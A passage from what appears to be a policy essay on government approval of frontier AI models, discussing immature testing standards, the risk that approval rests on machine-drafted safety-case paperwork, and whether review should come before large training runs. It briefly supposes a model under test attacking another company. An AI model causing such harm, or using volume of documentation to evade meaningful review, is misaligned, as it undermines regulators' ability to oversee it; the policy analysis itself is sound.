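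The objection that approval would freeze immature standards is harder to answer. A regulator who locked in a testing method in 2024 would probably have required tests of the finished model, which Apollo says could not have caught this year's most serious incident. The FDA's flexible wording for insulin controllers avoids this problem, but outsiders can't see what standard the agency applies. Aviation regulators are starting with learned components whose failure would do limited harm, but that option isn't open for a model that is being reviewed because of its worst uses.

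Approval could also depend on paperwork rather than safety, as it did with the Nimrod aircraft. The risk is greater with general-purpose AI because a developer can use its own models to draft hundreds of pages of a safety case in an afternoon. Reviewers would need to run their own tests and choose which records to see. At OpenAI, they currently have to request access to records.

If governments require approval, they will also have to decide when in development it should happen. The National Academies point out that the FAA generally gets involved early in an aircraft's development, whereas the US road safety agency usually gets involved near the end of a car's. An AI model can attack another company while its developer is still testing it, whereas a car does little harm before it leaves the factory. That favours the FAA's timing, with a review before each large training run. OpenAI has proposed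 documentation at that point, though so far OpenAI would review its own documentation.
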